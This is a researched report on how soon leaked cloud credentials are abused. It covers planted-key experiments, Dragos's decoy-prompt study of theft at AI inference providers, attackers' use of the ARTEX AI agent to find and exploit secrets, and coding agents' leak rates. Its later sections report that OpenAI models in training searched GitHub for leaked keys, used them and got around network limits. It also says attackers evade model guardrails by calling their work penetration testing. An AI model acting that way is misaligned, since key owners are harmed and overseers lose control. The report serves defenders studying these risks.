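| 2023 | Unit 42 | Not stated | Within 5 minutes | Not tested | Mapped the account; mined cryptocurrency once researchers lifted the quarantine |
| 2024 | Pack | A few | Minutes | Shop website: 3 days | Tested the keys; almost all GitHub requests came from one company |
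| 2024 | ramimac.me | 1 | Not tested | GitLab: none in a week | Nothing |
| 2024 | Cybenari, reported by ThreatDown | 1 per place | 127 seconds | npm: under 60 seconds; PyPI: 119 seconds; Pastebin: 50 minutes; web server: 47 hours; Docker Hub: 6.9 days | Called many AWS functions, including AI models |
| 2024 | Clutch Security, reported by Help Net Security | Not stated | Minutes | Docker Hub: minutes; PyPI, Pastebin and Postman Community: hours; GitLab, Reddit and others: 1 to 5 days; npm: none | Mapped accounts, sought more permissions, tried to run costly workloads |
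| 2025 | Entro, reported by Cabra | Not stated | 9 minutes at the fastest, 17 on average, across all sites | Pastebin and Reddit included in the same figures | Looked up spending and AI models, then tried to run the models |
| 2026 | Truffle Security | Not stated; 1 repository per site | 43 uses in the first hour | GitLab: 2 uses in the first hour; Bitbucket: none in 48 hours | Mostly validity checks |
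| 2026 | Codatus | 75 | 6 minutes at the earliest, mostly about 8 | Not tested | 134 validity checks, 5 requests to map accounts |

The results for GitHub are consistent, but those for other sites often contradict each other. On Docker Hub, where developers share packaged software called images, someone used Clutch's key within minutes and Ben Ari's after almost a week, but nobody even downloaded Orca's image. On GitLab, two tests recorded no use, while Truffle Security recorded two uses within an hour.

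The studies disagree most about npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Ben Ari recorded a use within 60 seconds and Clutch recorded none. Ben Ari suggests his result may come from several services that automatically download and run every new package, which could trigger the decoy without anyone looking for a key. But one IP address repeatedly used keys from both his npm package and his package on PyPI, the equivalent library for Python, which he takes as a sign of a real attacker. With one key per site, a single visitor can decide the result, so neither study reliably shows how soon someone uses a key published on npm.

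GitHub's consistency probably comes from its public feed of new activity. Truffle Security explains that scanners have to do more work to find recent changes on GitLab, and that Bitbucket offers no way to filter repositories by recent activity. On Docker Hub, a scanner must download an image before searching it. Storage buckets are harder still, because nobody can list them all and outsiders have to guess their names. Orca created 13 public buckets with guessable names, and outsiders found only one before the researchers posted some of the names online. The eight hours in the table came after the names were posted.

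According to the write-up of the GitLab test, GitHub delays its feed slightly so that its own secret detection can compete with attackers. If so, Comparitech's one minute is probably close to the fastest that a scanner relying on the feed could be.

### How far the timings can be trusted

Many of the published figures are the shortest time before any planted key was used, which tends to shrink as researchers plant more keys. If first uses come at random, an hour after planting on average, the earliest among 20 keys would come after about three minutes on average (60 ÷ 20). A typical owner would have far longer to respond.

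The two tests with the most keys suggest that this distortion is small where scanners run on a schedule. Codatus' first visits clustered around eight minutes, close to the minimum of six. On the Git host that Bourke and Grzelak used, outsiders tried 82% of the keys, and every first use came 30 minutes after publication, give or take 15 seconds. The researchers think the host's search feature probably took that long to list new files. On the paste site, outsiders tried only 9% of the keys during the week, so the 12-to-48-hour range leaves out the other 91%.

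The recording method can also add delay. Ben Ari and Truffle Security both used Canarytokens, which has a backup check for uses missing from the main log. According to Thinkst, that check relies on a report that AWS produces at most once every four hours. An alert from it could therefore arrive hours after the key was used. Ben Ari's shortest times cannot include a delay that long, but the longer times might.

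A bigger problem is that a request does not show why someone made it. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes leaked keys for systems at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The security consultant Philippe Caturegli tested whether the keys still worked and which internal systems they opened, and said he did nothing more. In a log, those requests could look the same as an attacker's first steps.

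Ben Ari tried to sort his visitors by checking their 45 IP addresses with 92 services that rate addresses. Only nine of the 4,140 ratings were "suspicious" or "malicious". He concluded that such ratings are useless for spotting this kind of attack, though the low count could also mean that some of the visitors were harmless.

Counting every visitor as an attacker may overstate how quickly attackers act, but other features of the tests hide attackers. Unit 42 found that the mining operation had blocked the account used in Unit 42's earlier leaks, so Unit 42 had to generate new, random accounts to attract the operation again. A test that reuses a familiar account may miss the more careful attackers, which could partly explain Truffle Security's empty result on Bitbucket.

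AWS's quarantine also interrupts visitors who might have gone on to abuse a key. It took effect as soon as Orca pushed its key. The low share of abuse in these tests therefore can't be applied to working keys with valuable permissions. When Unit 42 lifted the quarantine, reconnaissance turned into mining within minutes. Clutch's keys gave visitors access to a sandbox, and some tried to gain more permissions and move to other parts of it.

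Six of the eleven experiments in the table come from companies that sell security products or plan to. Their commercial interest shows more in how they describe the results than in the times they report. Pack, who ran his test as a student, also saw first uses within minutes on GitHub, so there is little reason to think the companies made up the short times. But they often call a key "exploited" when somebody has sent a request with it, and they tend to recommend the kind of remedy they sell. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds* quotes Clutch's chief executive, Ofir Har-Chen, as arguing that even the best security processes can't compete once a secret is exposed. Yet Clutch also released a free tool that disables AWS keys as soon as Amazon flags them, which makes sense only if a fast response still helps.

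### Why keys found within minutes still work years later

Planted keys on GitHub are first used within minutes, while repository scans find working keys that have been public for a median of 784 days or more. Both findings can be true because using a key does not disable it. A thief has no reason to revoke a useful key, and a scanner that checks whether a key is valid does not change it.

At least one outsider, Truffle Security, had already found and checked every leaked AWS key that it retested in August 2026, and most still worked. Among them were 112 keys with an early version of AWS's quarantine that Amazon stopped applying in 2023. AWS had known about those leaks for about three years or longer and had notified the owners.

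A leaked key can stay active long after someone has misused it. ProCheckUp's *From a GitHub Credential Leak to Cloud Compromise* describes an AWS root key that a security consultancy found in a client's code. Someone had created unfamiliar administrator accounts shortly after the apparent date of the leak, and the key remained active long afterwards. This is a single case, and the consultancy inferred the order of events from the dates, but it is a reason not to assume that a key has never been misused just because it has stayed active for a long time.

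Most leaked keys probably never reach that stage. Someone has to find the key, check it and decide the account is worth the trouble, and many keys fail at each step. In the Codatus test, 60 repositories were public for longer than a minute. Outsiders used keys from between 32 and 42 of them, but went beyond a validity check in only two. The keys opened bait accounts, and a busy company's account might have held their attention longer. But many real leaked keys also open nearly empty accounts, so a thief may check such a key and move on without the owner noticing.

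Other keys survive because few people look where they are, or because the people who look there want something else. Orca left an AWS key on a server that accepted any username and password. Intruders logged in within four minutes and tried hundreds of times to install malware and mining software, but nobody used the key. Visitors also reached Orca's test website within three minutes and ignored the key on one of its pages. Decoys attract much less attention on GitLab and Bitbucket than on GitHub. Truffle Security found that 80.9% of the live secrets it discovered on GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025 still worked six months later.

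Much less is known about other kinds of credential. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an xAI employee had leaked a key on GitHub that could have let anyone query the company's private AI models for two months. None of the experiments in the table used that type of key, so they give no estimate of how soon a stranger would have tried it. They also didn't include Google Cloud service account keys, the largest group of live credentials in Truffle Security's scan of 224 million repositories.

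## Planted keys in AI prompts: the Dragos experiment

In the experiments above, researchers mostly put keys where strangers could look for them. A coding agent can also expose a key without publishing anything. The AI model behind the agent usually runs on another company's servers, and the agent sends what it reads to those servers in a prompt, the text the model works from. If the agent opens a settings file containing a live credential, the credential leaves the owner's machine even if nobody has committed the file.

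In 2026, HD Moore and colleagues at the security company Dragos planted decoy keys in AI prompts to find out who was reading the prompts. They found attackers inside three companies that run AI models. The attackers tried the stolen keys, in some cases within hours.

### Who can read a prompt

An inference provider is a company that runs AI models for others. Many customers reach these providers through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes requests from one interface to a pool of providers. Some providers forward the request again instead of running the model themselves. Every company that handles a request can see the whole prompt and the response, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Agents usually resend the earlier part of a session with each new request, so a key that an agent has read once may be sent through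 these companies many times.

Customers can ask for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. The setting binds only the company that receives the request, and the customer has to trust that company to respect it. Stored prompts can leak without a break-in. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a service that left a database of customers' files, including chat records, open on the internet.

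### What Dragos planted

Dragos sells monitoring and incident response for industrial systems. Its chief research officer, Moore, created the hacking tool Metasploit. Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) describes how the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web links and decoy credentials. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that the AWS keys were real but opened only empty accounts with full logging.

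Because each decoy appeared in only one prompt, any use of it identified the prompt, the model, the router and the privacy setting. In principle, the decoys could have leaked from Dragos's own systems, but then their use would probably not have clustered at a few providers.

The researchers also mapped the routes that prompts took. They included a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time of the request. They then sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the next company's error message inside its own, so the nested messages revealed the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify.

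An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used key. Software may open a link for ordinary reasons, such as a web search or a malware check. Logging in to AWS with a key from someone else's prompt is much harder to explain innocently. On GitHub, though, many of the visitors who try planted keys may be security companies.

### Theft at three hosting providers

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied the real customers' requests that the providers were processing alongside the decoys.

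In the largest breach, the attacker stole all of the about two hundred AWS keys that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Dragos sent each key in a single request. This doesn't mean that the attacker copied all of the provider's traffic throughout the autumn. If Dragos identified those periods by looking at which keys were later used, the 100% theft rate is partly a result of that selection.

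Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, though KBY Technologies points out that this is unconfirmed. If Dragos is right, a ZDR setting could not have protected those requests, because the attacker copied them before the provider had anything to delete. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests did have the ZDR setting.

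The attacker went far beyond validity checks:

- listing the accounts' storage folders and searching the two AWS services where customers keep passwords and settings
- trying to enable paid AI models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running them, and to create separate keys for that service
- trying to add new users, which would have preserved access after the owner revoked the original key.

All this produced tens of thousands of requests to AWS. If most of them used the keys from late October, the attacker made at least 50 requests per key on average. In the Codatus test on GitHub, only five of 139 requests did more than check whether a key was valid. Dragos's decoys therefore show more about what a determined thief does with a key, although most of the evidence may come from one thief. The same attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers at once, because a single rented server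 used keys from both. On 1 November, that attacker used ARTEX, an AI attack framework, to check that keys they already had still worked.

### Resellers who kept the prompts

Other people obtained the decoys without breaking in. On one online marketplace for AI models, which Dragos did not name, each customer's request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers set low prices, turned on request logging and collected the prompts they received.

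These sellers looked like individuals on home internet connections. One, on a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with full control of the machines named in them. The same computer then tested several of the planted AWS keys. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a separate router that was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The router's operator told Dragos that it had stopped doing this.

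Customers who choose a reputable router may therefore still have their prompts read by an anonymous seller. According to Dragos's findings, reported by Cornelißen (2026) in *Dragos*, some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces also runs on stolen keys. A leaked key can thus help run a service whose operator collects more keys from its customers.

### Links that someone opened days later

Dragos also found that systems at a Chinese AI lab had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR). Dragos's post does not name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing a Reuters report, identifies it as MiniMax.

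*OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) describes an email that OpenRouter sent to customers about MiniMax. Someone had opened test links planted in prompts 40 to 130 hours after the requests finished. The pattern was the same whether MiniMax received the request directly or through another provider, and the same test with other models at those providers produced only one opened link, which points to MiniMax's systems as the source. Nobody used the AWS keys planted in the same prompts, so there is no sign of credential theft in this part of the study.

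MiniMax replied on 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them. The company had deleted the stored links and disabled the system on the forwarding routes it had confirmed. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

That would explain automatic visits after a few days, but other observations are harder to explain. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. This shows that someone kept the link, but not necessarily the rest of the prompt. Dragos concluded that whoever posted the link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, because it had given the provider only the link's first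 eight characters. But MiniMax's logs contained links, so the person could have found the full link there, and may even have been an employee looking into Dragos's complaint.

A program running on another company's cloud also tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only for MiniMax's models. The News International reports that MiniMax did not comment on these attempts or on the Feishu chat.

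One large US provider made delayed visits, as Chinese companies did. It was still opening a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published three days after Moore's post, announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn the ZDR label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for a particular model). Some of the 125 belonged to providers that Dragos had flagged, and others lost the label as a precaution. OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all potentially affected customers. It is also adapting Dragos's method to test providers continuously, and will require validation before restoring a ZDR label.

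OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed. Citing a post on X, Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said whether these are the three where Dragos found break-ins, so Miller's list is not evidence that any of them was breached.

Three providers published their own accounts, which Cornelißen summarises. Phala reported that an attacker had taken over a server that was handling customers' requests without its full security protections, and could read requests to one DeepSeek model from 21 October to 8 November. Dragos recorded its largest theft during this period, in late October, but has not linked the two. Novita disclosed that a routing error had sent some requests to MiniMax, where third parties may have read or stored them. Together AI disclosed a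 theft of stored prompts that began when a coding agent published an access token.

Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and advised users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and revoke it. That advice is sensible even though nobody used the AWS keys planted in MiniMax prompts, because customers cannot check who has kept a copy of their secrets.

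### How common prompt theft is

The two million prompts do not give a rate of theft for ordinary customers. The two hundred keys from the largest breach are about 0.01% of the prompts, but that figure leaves out the other two breaches and the resellers. It also depends on how many prompts Dragos chose to send to each provider. Only customers who used the breached provider were at risk from that breach, and those who always used it in late October faced a risk much higher than 0.01%.

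Miller says OpenRouter alone processes about 25 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and estimates that all the providers specialising in protected hardware, including Phala, together handle 0.5% or less of that traffic. To estimate the risk for a typical prompt, Dragos would have to weight its results by each provider's share of real traffic, which is difficult while the providers remain unnamed.

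Dragos could also have missed some thefts, because a decoy reveals a theft only if the thief uses it. And because Dragos planted the secrets itself, its results don't measure how often real agents include live credentials in their prompts.

### How the timing compares with GitHub

On GitHub, outsiders usually first try a planted key within about ten minutes of publication. The closest measure for stolen prompts is the time from sending the prompt to the first use of its key. Dragos describes this as "within hours" in some cases, but it also observed one attacker using secrets from two providers "almost immediately", so the fastest cases may have been quicker. Without a median or a full list of times, an owner can't estimate from these descriptions how long a key in a stolen prompt is likely to stay unused.

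A longer delay is still plausible. Anyone can follow GitHub's public feed, so thieves there compete with each other and with the automatic quarantine. An attacker inside a provider has little competition and can collect prompts first and search them later. The delay for the MiniMax links was even longer, at 40 hours, which is 300 times the eight minutes typical of first visits in the Codatus test. But those were visits to links, and a company's monitoring system would not need to make them quickly.

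The extra hours help an owner only if something alerts them to the leak. GitHub's reports to AWS about leaked keys do not cover private prompts. OpenRouter began emailing customers about MiniMax on 21 November, so for a key sent in mid-July, the warning came about four months later. The thefts at the three hosting providers also went unnoticed until Dragos reported them.

Dragos recommends that developers add decoy credentials to their own prompts and treat any use of one as an incident, anoni.net reports. If a thief tries the decoy, the developer could learn of the theft without waiting for the provider to notice it. Unique links raised an alarm in the MiniMax case, but AWS keys would not have.

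## Real attacks: AI agents that search for leaked keys

The thief who used Dragos's decoys also ran ARTEX to check that keys they already had still worked. Other attackers have also used ARTEX to search for keys. In a case Microsoft published in November 2026, an AI agent found a live credential on public GitHub. Five minutes after it began searching, it was taking data from the online store where the victim kept other passwords and keys. The search could have begun years after the leak, so the case is weak evidence about how soon new leaks are abused. It should worry the owners of old keys more, especially keys that nobody has yet bothered to exploit.

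### From fixed scripts to agents with a goal

The scanners that find planted keys mostly repeat the same fixed steps. Some then run a script that their operator prepared, as the mining operation in Unit 42's 2023 experiment did. A script is fast, but if a service rejects a request for a reason its author did not foresee, the script fails until a person repairs it.

An AI agent starts from a goal in ordinary language. A language model chooses a step, a program carries it out, and the result, including any error message, goes back to the model. The model then chooses the next step based on that result, so nobody has to write a script for each service in advance.

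ARTEX is an open-source tool of this kind for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that a developer known as "Autumn-27" released it on GitHub in July 2026 and that attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies and modified versions still circulate. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so each operator connects one. Attackers have mostly chosen DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and, according to the FBI, show no observable guardrails when the operator presents the work as penetration testing.

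People still pick the targets and supervise the runs in these attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists established hacking groups, including Salt Typhoon, that used the tool to speed up work they were already doing. The agent moves the attack from one step to the next, which a person would otherwise do by hand.

### Microsoft's five-minute case

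Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets. An application secret is a password for a program that a company has registered with Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service. Anyone who has the secret can sign in as the program and do whatever the company allows the program to do.

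Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian and written by one of its employees, retells the fastest case. The agent searched public GitHub, found a secret and signed in to Entra ID. Five minutes after the search started, it began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a service where companies store passwords and keys for their other systems. One leaked secret can therefore expose every secret in the vault that it gives permission to read.

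A batch of the agent's requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right version, without help from a person. A script could also have tried several versions, but only if its programmer had foreseen the problem. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, lists rapid changes to failed requests as a common sign of an agent, along with fast decisions and the use of newly discovered credentials.

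The case was part of a wider campaign. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that from 28 October attackers used a single IP address to sign in to several organisations' systems with leaked credentials that still worked. In one case, they took data from storage accounts as well as key vaults, and used the victim's Azure AI services.

The five minutes cover only the second part of the time that matters to an owner:

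time from leak to abuse = wait until someone searches + time from search to abuse

The first part can last minutes or years. The Microsoft case does not measure it, but the planted-key experiments cover both parts. The sponsored article confuses the two measurements when it concludes that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed. In 2020, long before agents like this existed, Comparitech's test recorded attempts to start servers within a minute of a leak.

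Five minutes isn't especially fast for an automated attack either, as the mining operation that Unit 42 studied showed. But one mining script can work in every AWS account because the requests are much the same, while valuable data is stored in a different place at each company, and finding it used to require a person.

### The FBI alert and other reported timings

The FBI issued its alert on ARTEX on 13 November 2026. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access, like that of an administrator, less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Agents also worked out what stolen Azure credentials allowed them to do, using checks that each took less than a second. The FBI warns that ARTEX produces a lot of traffic that may trigger alerts, but that defenders have little time to coordinate a response before the attacker is done.

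The three-hour figure is not specific to leaked keys, because the FBI's list of ways attackers get in includes software flaws, weak passwords and compromised suppliers as well as leaked credentials. The list also includes administrator passwords in websites' JavaScript files, where Demir and colleagues found most of their exposed keys.

Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), co-written by its incident-response business, Mandiant, covers intrusions with ARTEX and similar tools. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* quotes Google's figures for how long attackers took to get from a first compromised account to deep access: about four hours, and 15 minutes in one case.

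In a separate campaign, a criminal group used a team of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, called it "a mass exploitation campaign". His description suggests that the group broke into systems to get the credentials instead of collecting them from public code.

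### GitGuardian's test with nine planted credentials

Reports of successful attacks cannot show how reliably an agent finds keys, because people rarely report searches that find nothing. *ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли* (Antipov, 2026) describes how GitGuardian tested this in a laboratory. The company's researchers connected ARTEX to Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and directed it at a simulated GitHub repository with nine fake credentials in configuration files, in the commit history and on side branches.

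The researchers' copy of ARTEX had no built-in scanner for secrets. Only four of the about 45 AI attack frameworks that GitGuardian had catalogued, counting variants, had one, so the researchers wanted to know whether an agent could find secrets without it.

The researchers ran the agent 15 times, using five different instructions. In nine of those runs the agent searched the repository, and each time it found eight of the nine credentials. It started searching 6 to 13 seconds into those runs. It found AWS and Azure credentials, a database password, a GitHub token and a key for a language model. The researchers had deleted the AWS key from the current files straight after publishing it, but the agent recovered it from the repository's history.

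The ninth credential was in a commit that no longer belonged to any branch, the kind that Brizinov's search for force-pushes finds. A purpose-built scanner can therefore still beat an agent that relies on general skills.

Some of the instructions asked only for an assessment of the repository's security and did not mention secrets. The agent still searched configuration files and old commits for credentials, as a human security tester would. An attacker therefore does not have to think of looking for leaked keys. Someone with little expertise can ask for a way into a company, and the agent may search the company's public code first.

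In the other six runs, the agent never began a search, and Antipov gives no reason. The success rate of eight out of nine credentials therefore applies only to the 60% of runs in which the agent searched.

The model's restrictions also stopped the agent from using the credentials it found. This gives some protection against attackers who use Claude, but they can choose another model, and the FBI saw no such limits on the DeepSeek models that attackers favour.

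GitGuardian gave the agent the right repository, so the test leaves out the hardest part of a real search, which is finding that repository. GitHub has more than 200 million public repositories, and running a language model over all of them would cost far more than matching text patterns. Attackers would probably do better to find candidates with an ordinary scanner and have an agent examine them.

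Agents may be most useful for generic passwords, which scanners cannot test automatically. An agent can read the surrounding files, which may name the server and the user. GitGuardian's agent found the database password, but the test ended before it could show whether the agent would have worked out where to use it.

### OpenAI's models found leaked keys too

An AI system can search for leaked keys even when its operator never intended it to. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 17 September 2026) covers six cases of misalignment that OpenAI had disclosed, in which its models did something their developers did not intend. The cases include models that searched GitHub for leaked keys and used them, as well as models that uploaded data publicly and got around limits on their network access.

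OpenAI was training these models, not attacking anyone. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and a stranger's key might give it access to a service it needs to complete one. That could explain the searches, but it is only a guess.

In the planted-key experiments, the requests came from thieves, researchers or security companies, all of whom had chosen to look for keys. The disclosure adds a new case, in which an agent uses a key without the knowledge of the company running the agent. The log entry would look much like a thief's, and the key's owner could still face a bill or lose data. An owner who considers only whether a hacker has found the key could therefore overlook this risk.

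OpenAI's account is also more credible in one respect than some of the vendors' accounts, because OpenAI was admitting a fault in its own models. But six reports that a company chose to publish can't show how often its models do this, or whether other developers' models do it too.

### How much the case reports prove

The published timings start and stop at different points, and none of them starts when a key leaks:

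| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's case | Agent begins to search GitHub | Agent begins to take data from the key store | 5 minutes |
| FBI alert | Attacker first targets an organisation | Privileged access | Under 3 hours in some intrusions |
| Google, quoted by Tracebit | First compromised account | Deep access | About 4 hours; 15 minutes in one case |
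| Google, reported by The Hacker News | Start of the campaign | Thousands of compromised credentials | Under 6 hours |
| GitGuardian's test | Start of the run | First search step | 6 to 13 seconds |
| Tracebit's test | Start of the run, inside an AWS account | First confirmed objective | Medians of 12 to 48 minutes, depending on the model |

Microsoft's report documents one case well enough that defenders can't reasonably assume an intruder will need a day to find the valuable data. But one case doesn't show how fast a typical intrusion is. Security companies publish the attacks that surprise them, so an agent that spent three days on a useless key would go unreported. Most victims also see only the end of an attack, while Microsoft was well placed to time the whole sequence because it owns GitHub and runs both the sign-in service and the key store.

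The reports also don't show how often these attacks happen. ThreatRoundup points out that the FBI's December announcement contains no count of incidents. The closest substitute is the number of ARTEX control panels that anyone can reach over the internet. The November alert put it at more than 1,600. A later count, which ThreatRoundup takes from The Hacker News, found 8,427 in data collected up to 24 November. Of those, 7,596 first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the tool, so the withdrawal clearly didn't stop it from spreading. However, the counts include panels that belong to researchers and professional testers and miss those behind firewalls, and a single panel may have launched many attacks or none.

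Investigators sometimes recover an agent's own logs of what it did, but these may record successes that never happened. Antipov reports that Amazon, which found campaigns to steal keys for AI services, could not independently confirm all the results in the agents' logs. Investigators therefore need to check a timeline built from such logs against the victim's logs.

Controlled tests also show how often agents fail. Tracebit, which sells decoys, gave agents limited access to a replica of a company's AWS account that contained deliberate weaknesses. The agents ran on AntiFox, a modified version of ARTEX that attackers have also used against real AWS accounts. Without decoys, they reached an objective, such as obtaining more permissions or protected data, in 58 of 60 runs. After Tracebit added nine traps, including a fake security report that described the account's real weaknesses as decoys,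 the agents succeeded in only 11 of 59 runs.

The times in the last row of the table come from those 11 successes, and the shortest "median", 12 minutes, comes from a single run. Agents would probably have been faster without the traps. Tracebit designed both the account and the traps, so neither success rate applies to a real company. But the two rates differ enough to show that an agent's success depends heavily on what it finds after signing in, and reports of successful attacks leave that out.

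### What faster abuse does to old leaks

Most leaked keys that still work have been public for years. Many have probably survived because exploiting them was not worth anyone's time. A thief has a reason to pursue a key when

p × V > c

where p is the chance that the key leads to something valuable, V is the value, and c is the cost of finding out. If one key in a hundred is worth $1,000 to a thief, the average key is worth $10. An hour of a skilled person's work usually costs more than that, so a sensible thief leaves the key alone. A few minutes of a cheap model's work may well cost less.

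The thief may not pay for the search. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums that runs on stolen AI keys. The owner of a stolen key is then billed for the search for more keys.

A person who needed half an hour to work out what each of Truffle Security's 543,699 live credentials opens would take about 272,000 hours, or 136 years of full-time work. A hundred agents working in parallel, at five minutes per key, would finish in 19 days. The half hour is an assumption, and the five minutes come from a single successful attack, so the real figures could be several times higher. Even then, agents would make it feasible to do a job that no gang would have attempted by hand.

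Many leaked keys open nearly empty accounts, which used to make the valuable keys harder to find. A person might give up after trying several worthless keys, but an agent can keep trying more.

It is therefore less reassuring that a key has been public for two years without any sign of abuse. This may only mean that nobody thought the key was worth an hour's work, and that can change without the owner doing anything. The owner is also in a worse position than someone who leaked a key this morning and might still remember doing it, because the owner may not know that the key is public or which software still depends on it. Once an agent tries the key, the owner could have only minutes to find out.

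It is still unclear whether attackers have started working through the old keys. The credentials in Microsoft's campaign still worked when the attackers found them, which is consistent with old leaks, but the leaks could also have been recent. Truffle Security's billing data from July 2026, the month ARTEX was released, could be a baseline. If the company repeats the survey and finds that abandoned accounts have started to run up bills, attackers have probably begun using the old keys.

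## How AI agents leak credentials: measured rates and known incidents

Coding agents also add to the number of leaked keys. In 2025, commits made with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at about twice the average rate on public GitHub. This doesn't prove that the agent caused the difference, because those commits may also differ in size, author and type of project. The causes are clearer in individual incidents. In several, a person committed a file in which the agent's software had saved a password, or a thief copied stored records of an agent's work, so the agent itself published nothing.

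### How a key gets out

A key can leak from an agent's session in at least five ways:

1. The agent needs a key to make a program run, so it copies the key into the source code and commits the code to a public repository.
2. The key is in a configuration file, and the agent commits that file along with the rest of the project.
3. The agent proposes a command that contains a password. The developer approves the command permanently, the agent's software saves its full text in a settings file, and someone later commits the file.
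4. The agent prints the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start, to find out why something has failed. Developers often store keys there to keep them out of the code. The keys end up in a log or in the chat.
5. The agent's software saves a record of the session, called a trace or transcript, which includes whatever the agent read. Someone commits the record, or a thief copies it from the place where a company stores it.

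Developers leaked keys through source code and configuration files long before they used agents, and most scanners search those files. Saved commands and session records can also contain keys, but fewer people know this.

It is often unclear whether an agent or a person caused a leak. According to daily.dev's summary, GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in files that connect AI models to outside tools. The agent's software reads these files, which spread with AI tools, to learn how to sign in to each tool, and the quickest way to set one up is to paste in the key. A person may have pasted and committed the key, so the figure may include leaks that involved no action by an agent.

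### GitGuardian's comparison for 2025

GitGuardian measured a leak rate of 3.2% for commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% for all public commits on GitHub. The company cautioned against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers remain in control.

The percentages are probably the number of secrets divided by the number of commits, because GitGuardian's totals for the year also work out at 1.5 secrets per 100 commits. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) instead describes them as the share of commits that leaked a secret. If they are secrets per commit, a commit with ten keys counts ten times, and Claude Code's rate could be higher because its commits leak more keys at once, even if they don't leak more often.

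The size of the commits could explain the gap too:

secrets per commit = secrets per line × lines per commit

The leak rate for Claude Code commits is 2.1 times the overall rate. If those commits are also 2.1 times as long on average, they contain no more secrets per line than other code. That is plausible, because an agent can write a whole feature in one commit, while a person might spread the same work over several. GitGuardian lists the larger amount of code people produce with AI as one of the factors behind the leaks. But even if commit size explains the whole gap, a company that uses agents to write twice as much code should still expect about twice as many leaks.

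Claude Code's users may also be less experienced. GitGuardian notes that people who aren't developers now build apps with AI, and beginners may not know that a key doesn't belong in the code. Suppose beginners leak at a rate of 4% and experienced developers at 1%, whether or not they use an agent. To produce the rates GitGuardian measured, beginners would have to make 17% of all public commits and 73% of those made with Claude Code. These leak rates are invented, but they suggest that inexperience alone could explain the whole difference only if beginners made a much larger share of Claude Code commits than of public commits overall.

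The type of project matters because some programs need more keys than others. An app that calls an AI model needs a key for that model and often others for databases and search services. If people who use Claude Code build more of these apps, they have more keys to leak. New projects also probably leak more than old ones, since developers usually add keys when they first connect a service. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before, and eight of the ten fastest-growing kinds of secret were for AI services. Still, AI-service secrets made up less than 5% of all the leaks it counted that year and less than a tenth of the growth in leaks.

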